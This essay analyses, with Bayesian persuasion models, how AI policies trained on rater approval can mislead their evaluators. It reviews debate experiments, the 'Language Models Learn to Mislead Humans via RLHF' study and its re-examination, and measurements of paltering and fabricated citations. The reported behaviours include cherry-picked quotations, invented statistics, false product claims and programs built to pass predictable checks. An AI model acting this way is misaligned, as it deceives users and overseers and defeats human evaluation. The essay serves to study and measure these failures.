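The rater reads three passages in every case. The last rule does best because the policy's list gives information about all 20 passages, and the random draw makes padding the list risky. It also works for a rater who neglects selection, because she only has to judge whether each passage supports the answer. If the policy had to name only ten passages, she would approve more answers of both kinds and get 81 verdicts right.

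These figures assume that the search is fair and the passages are independent. A policy that writes its own queries could collect 12 passages that all repeat one mistaken source, and the draw would not reveal this.

### When a second sender reveals more

A second AI could look for what the first left out. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) adds a defence attorney to the prosecutor example. The prosecutor alone wins convictions in 60 of 100 cases. The defence attorney alone would investigate nothing, and the judge would acquit everyone. When both choose investigations, the judge learns the truth in every case.

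Each side can add information but can't remove what the other has revealed. Suppose the prosecutor's evidence leaves the judge thinking the probability of guilt is 0.5, so she convicts. The defence attorney then gains from a further investigation that reveals the truth, because half of these defendants are innocent. If the probability is 0.3, she acquits, and the prosecutor gains by investigating further. One side wants to reveal more unless the probability is 0 or 1.

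Gentzkow and Kamenica turn this into a general test. With two or more senders, a set of beliefs can arise in equilibrium exactly when every sender's payoff equals its concave closure at each of those beliefs. Two copies of an approval-seeking policy have the same payoff function, which meets this condition at rater beliefs of 0 and 0.5, so the outcome with 60 approvals can still be an equilibrium. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, because neither copy can withdraw evidence the other has shown, but it gives both copies a lower payoff. Adding a sender helps here only if its objective differs from the first sender's.

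Opposed senders may still share an interest in secrecy. In another version of the trial, the judge is unsure whether the CIA obtained a terrorist's confession legally or by torture. Both attorneys want to keep terrorists from learning the CIA's methods. At one intermediate strength of this concern, the judge can be left with a belief of 0.25 or 0.75. With a prior of 0.3, the judge may then get only 75 of 100 verdicts right, compared with all 100 when the attorneys share no such concern. Two AIs could have a similar common interest if, for example, the developer penalised both for long answers.

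More competition doesn't always help the receiver. Gentzkow and Kamenica construct a case in which two senders are each willing to reveal a useful fact but not everything. If both reveal a less useful fact instead, neither wants to add the useful one, and the receiver does worse than she would with a single sender.

Their results also require that each sender can run any investigation and that the receiver can process everything without effort, so no sender can bury an opponent's evidence under irrelevant material. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, find that the effect of competition is ambiguous in general. Competition can leave the receiver with less information than collusion unless each sender can produce any more informative outcome by itself, whatever the others reveal.

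Real passages may not allow this. Suppose an opposing AI can find a decisive objection to half of the wrong answers and never finds one to a right answer. The first AI can then commit to a policy that supports 60 wrong answers instead of 30. The opponent exposes 30 of them, and the rater approves the other 30 along with the 30 right answers, the same numbers as without the opponent. In this example, she benefits only if the opponent can expose more than four sevenths of the wrong answers. If it can expose 80 percent, she approves just 14 wrong answers and gets 86 verdicts right.

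The outcome is different when each sender provides evidence only about its own product, as when two AIs offer rival answers with their own sources. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) assumes no cost of attention and finds that each of several similar senders reveals more as their number grows, with disclosure becoming complete only in the limit. Jain and Whitmeyer add a cost of attention to a model with two senders, and find that when it is above a certain level, the senders can give the receiver as much information as she would have chosen for herself. At such costs she wants to learn about only one sender, and if that sender holds back, she can learn about the other instead.

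There is some laboratory evidence that competition helps. In an experiment also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) found that two competing senders who revealed information publicly, one after the other, revealed more in total than a single sender.

### When the senders' biases cancel out

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* studies when a user can get the benefit of a well-aligned AI from several misaligned ones. The condition is that her utility lies near the convex hull of theirs, meaning that some weighted average of the AIs' utilities is close to hers, apart from a constant.

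The paper's example is a doctor who consults AIs sponsored by drug companies. Each AI wants the patient to do well but also favours its sponsor's drug. If every prescription benefits exactly one sponsor, averaging the AIs' preferences cancels out the sponsor biases and leaves only the patient's interest, even if no single AI is trustworthy.

The proof starts from the fact that, in equilibrium, no AI gains by switching to the conversation rule that a perfectly aligned AI would use. Taking a weighted average over the AIs shows that the user wouldn't gain much from such a switch either. If the weighted average of the AIs' utilities differs from hers by at most ε, her equilibrium payoff is within 2ε of what an aligned AI would give her. This argument requires her to act the same way whichever AI switches, which is true if an aligned AI could tell her the best action. If she evaluates all the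 AIs and uses only the best one, the guarantee holds without that requirement.

A bias that all the AIs share doesn't cancel out. Suppose three drug companies each add a bonus of 0.3 to their AI's utility when the doctor prescribes their drug, but sometimes the best treatment is no drug. The AIs' average utility is then biased towards prescribing a drug by 0.1. The best choice of constant leaves ε at 0.05, so the doctor could lose up to 0.1 compared with an aligned AI. Adding a fourth company with its own drug reduces the shared bias in the average but doesn't remove it.

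Policies rewarded only for approval are even further from meeting the condition. If one AI gains from approval and another from rejection, every weighted average of their payoffs depends only on the verdict, whereas the rater cares only about whether the verdict is right. The theorem therefore gives her no guarantee. Gentzkow and Kamenica's result still predicts full disclosure here, because it relies on the AIs having opposed interests rather than on this condition.

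The condition would hold if both AIs also gained a little from right verdicts. In the earlier example, a single policy that earned a bonus of ρ for a right verdict revealed everything only when ρ exceeded 1. If two opposed AIs each earn this bonus, their biases cancel and any positive ρ is enough in theory. The developer would still need to know which verdicts were right to give the bonus, though the bonus could perhaps be only a small part of the reward.

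The paper tests whether suitable averages exist. In one test, 100 variations of a prompt led a language model to rate films differently, and the researchers looked for the weighted combination of these ratings closest to average human ratings. Its error was about 75 percent lower than that of the best single variation. On 1,000 ethical scenarios, where the same model with another prompt stood in for the human, the reduction was about 52 percent. The weights matter, since a plain average did worse than the best single variation on films.

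These results support the idea that different errors can partly cancel out. They don't show that competing AIs would disclose what they know. The researchers also needed human ratings to find the weights. The theory assumes that the user knows each AI's conversation rule, which is as demanding as assuming that a rater knows one policy's selection rule.

### Consultancy and debate

Researchers have tested the effect of adding a second adviser by comparing consultancy with debate. In consultancy, one adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time. In debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as an AI alignment method in 2018, hoping that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

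In the persuasion models, if the odds are even at the start and the judge accepts when indifferent, a single consultant can win every time by revealing nothing, and the judge is right half the time. Two opposed advisers who can prove any true claim should reveal the truth every time.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) found a smaller difference in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Human advisers had read a long story, and the judges saw only the arguments and quotations that the advisers chose to reveal. Judges chose the correct answer from two options 84 percent of the time after debates and 74 percent after consultancies. Consultancy did far better than the model predicts, perhaps because the judges could question the consultant and the story offered limited support for a wrong answer.

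In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate similar questions. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time and model judges 76 percent, compared with 60 and 48 percent when they saw no arguments. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, as we would expect if persuasive skill helps the debater with the right answer more than it helps the other.

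Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested weaker models as judges of stronger ones in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate beat consultancy across their tasks when the consultant had to defend an answer assigned at random. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped on reading tasks where only the debaters had the text, but results on other tasks were mixed. Random assignment makes consultancy look worse than it would if the consultant picked its own answer and was usually right.

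Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) later studied judges with strong prior beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, they asked people with mainstream or sceptical views to judge claims about COVID-19. Debate again led to more accurate judgements than consultancy, and helped people with mainstream views more. A second adviser can therefore help a judge whose prior is wrong, but may help least when the prior is furthest from the truth.

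*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helps human judges correct themselves but doesn't do the same for weaker AI judges. This matters for training because a reward model usually replaces the human rater. If that model is weaker than the debaters and doesn't correct its judgments, adding a second AI could improve people's verdicts without improving the scores that the policy learns from.

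## Do findings of cherry-picking under RLHF match the predictions?

The best-known experiment on this question found that RLHF made people approve more wrong answers, as the persuasion models predict. It is weak evidence of cherry-picking, though, because in its reading task the policy was usually given too little of the text to determine which answer was right. Later studies measure misleading half-truths, invented citations and people's preference for citations. None of them trains a policy on approval and then counts the genuine passages it left out.

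### Two tasks and three rewards

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues compared policies before and after RLHF on reading and programming tasks.

The reading task used questions from QuALITY, whose passages average about 5,000 tokens, or word pieces. For each question, Wen and colleagues kept only the correct answer and the most popular wrong one. The policy picked one and wrote an argument for it. The programming task used algorithmic problems from APPS, which have an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

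For the reading task, they trained one policy against a task-specific reward model, fitted to people's ratings of answers and arguments, and another against a general reward model. The general model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between the outputs of two language models.

The researchers had too few ratings of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with this reward, 0.63 with each other, and 0.49 with true correctness.

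Thirty-five experienced readers judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each and the passage on the screen. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Evaluators didn't know which policy had produced an output. They rated their confidence that it was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, and anything above 50 counted as approval.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
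|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the result, reports a fall of 1.8 points for the general reward. Depending on the setup, between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators made more errors after training, so the results aren't due to a few gullible people.

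We can work out which mistakes became more common from the changes in the approval and error rates. As shares of all answers, false approvals minus false rejections equal the approval rate minus the share of correct answers, and their sum is the error rate. If the share of correct answers stayed the same, evaluators made about 14 more false approvals per 100 programs and no more false rejections. In the reading task with the task-specific reward, they made about 11 more false approvals and 5 more false rejections per 100 answers. The persuasion models don't predict the extra false rejections, because the best policy for winning approval supports every correct answer.

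Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness and had people judge answers to a sample of 160 questions. Correctness rose, and false approvals rose much less than under the other rewards. This supports the view that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made wrong answers more convincing.

The evidence of cherry-picking comes from examples and evaluators' comments. In one example, the question was whether a story's Belphins were robots or aliens. Both the trained and untrained policies quoted the story in support of the wrong answer, but the evaluator found only the trained policy's quotations convincing. In another, the trained policy invented economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The untrained policy also invented evidence, but less plausibly. Wen and colleagues don't count cherry-picked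 and fabricated evidence separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the rise in false approvals. Their examples also include arguments that became more consistent or contained subtler fallacies after training.

### What the re-examination found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on the experiment and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* on ICLR's blog track. During training, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. In 86 to 88 percent of cases, GPT-4o judged that the shortened story didn't contain enough to settle the answer. GPT-4o chose the correct answer from the full stories more than 90 percent of the time, so it could do the task well enough to make this judgement.

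Neither reward model had access to the story. Each scored an argument given only the question and its two options, so it could reward the argument for sounding right but couldn't compare it with the story.

When Chandna and colleagues reran the general-reward experiment with roughly the original setup, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. The trained policy answered about 98 percent of questions with the same letter, either A or B. The starting policy released with the original code already chose B 88.5 percent of the time.

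They then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts longer inputs, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original it went from about 52 to about 50 percent.

In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but shortened the policy's stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the large gain had depended on access to the story. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but the missing text alone didn't bring the hacking back, so the change of model or the reasoning step must also have mattered.

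They also define reward hacking as reward rising while accuracy falls. A policy that became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed at chance would not meet this definition, but it would fit Wen and colleagues' main claim.

For programming, Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming policy or the policy with the task-specific reward.

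The correction by Chandna and colleagues covers one of three setups, changes the base model and includes no human evaluators. It shows that a policy with access to the story can learn to answer correctly, but it doesn't test whether people would approve fewer of its mistakes. People who trusted the policy enough to approve without evidence would still approve the 28 percent of answers that were wrong. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in systems trained on feedback from users.

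### The original team's reply

The original team replied that they deliberately hid the story from the task-specific reward model because a person with limited time can't check every answer against a long article. Earlier debate experiments had also hidden the text from judges. They said that truncation is common in popular training software, and that leading laboratories may have enough computing power to avoid it but many other companies may not. They still describe the misleading behaviour as unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

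The argument about limited time is reasonable for a reward model. WebGPT's raters, for example, relied mostly on extracts that the policy had chosen. But Chandna and colleagues point out that judges in the earlier debate work had other aids for assessing an argument. They also note that the original paper doesn't mention the hidden story or the shortened inputs.

The argument doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the policy. Weak supervision means the supervisor has less information than the system she supervises, but here the policy had too little information as well. The people in the final test had the whole passage, so they could have had more information than the policy.

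### A policy with little to select

A sender can disclose selectively only if it has evidence to withhold. If 86 to 88 percent of the shortened stories leave the two options equally likely, even a perfectly honest policy could answer only about 56 or 57 percent of questions correctly.

So for most questions, the policy had no private knowledge of the answer. It could still quote a misleading line from the opening, but it couldn't hide a contradictory passage that it had never read. The reading experiment therefore mainly tests persuasive fabrication. Cheap talk fits it better than a model in which the sender chooses among genuine passages, except that the evaluators didn't discount the arguments as fully informed receivers would.

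The policy may have had some information about the correct answer. Wen and colleagues report that correctness improved when they rewarded it directly, so the shortened stories or the wording of the options must have contained some clues. The GPT-4o check tested whether the text settled the answer beyond doubt, and a text that fails this test can still make one answer more likely.

### Are these the errors of a Bayesian rater?

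High false approval rates don't by themselves show that raters reason badly. About half of the reading answers were correct, and a Bayesian rater with a prior of 0.5 and an approval threshold of 0.5 can approve every answer. Even with a prior of about 0.41, such a rater could reach the highest false approval rate in the table, 70.2 percent.

The limit on false approvals depends on how confident evaluators had to be before they approved an answer. If they reported whichever option was closest to their belief, they would have chosen 75 percent only when their belief was at least 0.625. At a prior of 0.5, that would limit false approvals to 60 percent, and both reading policies exceeded this after training. But evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, so they had reason to approve whenever their belief was even slightly above one half, which would raise the limit.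 Without knowing how evaluators used the scale, we can't rule out that they were Bayesian.

The error rate is a better test. A rater who has a correct prior and understands the selection rule should do no worse than if she ignored the evidence, which would make her wrong 50 percent of the time on a two-way choice. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5 percent of the time. If half the answers were correct, they approved wrong answers about 17 percentage points more often than correct ones. Before training, they approved correct answers about 14 points more often.

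Evaluators were right less than half the time, which points to a mistaken prior or selection neglect. General overconfidence in the policy can't explain this result, because an evaluator who trusted every answer would still be right half the time. To do worse, evaluators must have found wrong answers more convincing than correct ones.

The choice of wrong options may have contributed, because each was the one that had tempted the largest number of earlier readers. Evaluators may have leaned towards that option before they read the argument, or the passage may have contained more lines that seemed to support it. In the second case, an evaluator who did not account for how the lines were selected would have taken them as fair evidence.

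With the general reward, the error rate was 48.2 percent, so evaluators gained almost nothing from the arguments. The persuasion model predicts this result when the policy selects evidence optimally, but a policy with no information to offer would also produce it, so we can't tell which happened.

### How the sampling affects the comparison

Wen and colleagues selected the evaluators' questions according to whether the policies before and after training had answered them correctly. They first drew 200 questions that both policies got right or both got wrong, balancing the two groups, and then added 50 that only one policy got right. They reweighted the verdicts to estimate approval, correctness and error for the full set of questions, but calculated the false approval rate only from questions that both policies got wrong.

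The 58.5 percent figure may therefore depend heavily on those 50 questions. If the policies differed on half of the full set, these questions would carry half the weight, and the standard error would be about 4 points even if every verdict were independent, putting the estimate about two standard errors above 50 percent. If the policies differed more often, the estimate would be less certain. This result should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

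In the programming task, the sampling also makes it unfair to compare the evaluators with a rule of rejecting every program. The starting policy solves only about 35 percent of problems in the full set, but between 40 and 60 percent of the 250 programs judged from each policy must have been correct. The full-set rate is therefore the wrong prior for the programs the evaluators saw, and an evaluator who noticed that about half of hers worked had good reason not to reject everything. Rejecting every program would give an error rate of about 35 percent on the full set, well below the evaluators' 45.7 percent after training, but those two rates come from different mixes of correct and incorrect programs.

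The confidence ratings are also inconclusive. A policy that maximizes approvals should leave approving raters barely convinced. But after training, evaluators in the reading task approved more wrong answers with 100 percent confidence. In the programming task, the increase was mainly in approvals with 75 percent confidence.

Wen and colleagues warn against treating these ratings as probabilities, and the payments for the programming task show why. An evaluator who claimed full confidence earned $9 if her verdict was correct and $1 if it was wrong. If she claimed 75 percent confidence, she earned $4 or $2. An evaluator who thought her verdict had an even chance of being correct would therefore expect $5 from claiming certainty and $3 from claiming 75 percent. An evaluator maximising her pay would always have claimed certainty.

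### What evaluators could check

A passage of 5,000 tokens is about 3,700 words, which takes around 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Evaluators had three minutes, which was enough to look for a quoted line and read the text around it. Most could not have read the whole passage to check for contrary evidence, even if they wanted to.

Evaluators with a three-minute limit used all of it both before and after RLHF. Programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The extra errors therefore arose because the same effort had become less useful for finding mistakes, not because evaluators made less effort.

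If a committed policy makes its evidence strong enough to deter checking, raters should approve without searching. These evaluators kept searching, which fits a policy that supports every answer it can and leaves raters to find the errors. They may also have kept searching because people tend to use all the time they are given.

The programming results match a different prediction, that checks stop protecting the rater when the policy can anticipate them. In one example, the trained policy's program passed four tests written by an evaluator, who was certain that it worked, but it passed only 26.8 percent of the full test set. Incorrect programs from the starting policy typically failed the first test.

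The policy learned to pass the simplest APPS tests, and this helped it pass the similar tests that evaluators wrote, which it never saw during training. Its incorrect programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated branches, so evaluators found them harder to understand by reading and relied more on testing. This fits the prediction that training on approval favours answers that are hard to check, although the limit on program length may also have made the code denser.

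### Newer measurements of selection and citation

Paltering, or using literally true statements to mislead, is close to cherry-picking. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Machine Bullshit*, using the shopping chatbots from their earlier work on simulated outcomes. They report that paltering rose by 57.8 percent after RLHF in the shopping task, and by 7.9 and 4.1 percent on two other sets of prompts. The loss in customers' utility associated with each instance also rose, from 0.49 to 0.89. A language model identified the paltering. It agreed reasonably well with people's majority verdicts, but individuals often disagreed about what counted as paltering.

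We can read an experiment in the same paper as a signal structure. In equal numbers of cases, the chatbot had information that a product included the feature a customer wanted, information that the product lacked it, or no information about it.

| What the chatbot knew | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
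| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, 73 percent of these claims came from cases where the chatbot knew the feature was present. After training, 39 percent did, barely above the one third a customer could have assumed without asking. If a customer needs at least a 50 percent chance that the chatbot knows the feature is present, a committed sender could make the claim in at most half of the cases where it does not know this. The trained chatbot made it in 76 percent of those cases. This looks like a policy optimising against a fixed reward, with nothing to stop it from making its favoured message uninformative.

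Excluding cases where the chatbot knew nothing, 59 percent of its claims after training were true, so a customer could still reasonably believe one. The experiment tested for false or unfounded claims rather than selected passages, but selection can be measured the same way, by counting the messages sent in each state.

The link between invented citations and RLHF is less certain. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to twelve models from different stages of training. In models trained beyond the base stage, asking for citations raised the share of responses with a fabricated citation from 34 to 74 percent. In base models, the share fell from 9 to 1 percent, partly because these models rarely cite anything.

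Most of the increase was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, before any training on preferences. Training for raters' approval may therefore not be the main cause. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, because nobody varied the reward.

Studies of user preferences show what a policy could exploit, even when the studies include no training. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed users' choices between answers from AI search systems. Users favoured answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations (estimated effect 0.27) helped almost as much as supporting ones (0.29). Contradictory citations had no significant effect. A policy trained on these choices would gain from adding citations, even irrelevant ones.

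*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in 12,249 comparisons from a scientific question-answering site. Researchers with access to the sources preferred responses that cited a wider range of sources but had fewer citations in total. A one-standard-deviation increase in the difference between two responses raised the chance of being preferred by 1.8 percentage points for range of sources and lowered it by 3.5 percentage points for number of citations. The researchers' expertise and access to sources may explain why their preferences differed from those of ordinary users, but the two studies also differ in their questions and methods.

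Experiments with one-sided advisers come closest to testing whether a persuader helps the person deciding. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, participants' accuracy went from 51.25 to 48.75 percent after they heard from a single adviser, which was not a significant change. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, it went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. These results fit the prediction that a rater gains nothing from a sender who only wants the rater's agreement. But the experimenters assigned each adviser a side and didn't train it on participants' approval, so the advisers couldn't learn which evidence was most persuasive.

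### Predictions that remain untested

The evidence supports the broad predictions that training on a flawed measure of approval can make wrong answers more convincing and that a policy can learn to get past predictable checks. No study has directly tested the more specific predictions about selected passages.

Wen and colleagues didn't vary evaluators' priors, so their data can't show whether false approvals follow the bound based on prior odds. They used one time limit per task and never described the policy's habits to evaluators. They also didn't measure how often a given kind of genuine quotation accompanied correct versus wrong answers, so we don't know whether a trained policy would withhold support from some wrong answers, as a committed sender does, or attach it to every answer it can.

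### An experiment that could separate the explanations

For each question, a better experiment would give the policy an answer written by another model and the same 20 genuine passages, and the policy would only choose three passages to show. Because it couldn't change the answer or write its own text, any change in approval would have to come from selection. Before training, the experimenters would confirm that a model with all 20 passages could usually determine whether the answer was right.

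Raters would judge an initial set of these answers, and the experimenters would fit a reward model to those judgments and use it to train the policy. They would compare this policy with one that chooses passages at random and one that is rewarded when raters judge answers correctly. Experts would label a held-out set of answers. The experimenters could then count how often each kind of passage accompanied correct and wrong answers, and check whether the omitted passages would have changed an expert's judgment.

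New raters would judge the trained policy's choices under conditions that vary three things:

- **The prior.** Either 30 or 50 percent of the answers would be correct, and raters would know which. They would also state their own belief before they saw any passages, as judges did in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.
- **The cost of checking.** Raters would earn £1 for a correct verdict. Some could pay 5 or 25 pence to learn whether an answer was right, and others would have no way to check.
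- **Knowledge of the selection rule.** Some raters would know nothing about it, some would know only that an AI chose the passages, and some would know how often it finds three supporting passages for correct and wrong answers.

The next table gives predicted false approval rates, assuming the trained policy behaves like the one in the earlier 20-passage example, which finds three supporting passages for 96 percent of wrong answers. It compares raters who correctly account for the selection rule ("informed") with raters who ignore it ("neglectful").

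| Correct answers | Check available | Informed raters | Neglectful raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | 0%, because they reject everything | 96% |
| 30% | 25p | 0%, because they check | 96% |
| 30% | 5p | 0%, because they check | 0%, because they check |
| 50% | None | 96% | 96% |
| 50% | 25p | 0%, because they check | 96% |
| 50% | 5p | 0%, because they check | 0%, because they check |

With half the answers correct and no check, both kinds of rater approve 96 percent of wrong answers. This is close to the situation in the reading experiment, and it explains why false approvals alone couldn't show how evaluators reasoned. The raters' beliefs would still differ, at 0.51 for informed raters and 0.89 for neglectful ones. The experiment should therefore also measure beliefs, paying raters under a rule that makes honest reporting their best strategy. Because stating a belief might change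 how people judge, only half the raters should state theirs.

The groups would probably contain both kinds of rater, so the differences would be smaller than in the table. The experiment would need about 390 independent verdicts on wrong answers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a ten-point difference between false approval rates near 50 percent. It would need more if each person judged many answers.

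The experimenters could then retrain the policy on each group's ratings. If it still supported almost every wrong answer after informed raters had stopped approving, it would be acting like a policy trained against a fixed reward. If 30 percent of answers were correct, no rater could check them, and the policy's support for wrong answers fell towards 43 percent, its selection of evidence would have moved close to the committed sender's.
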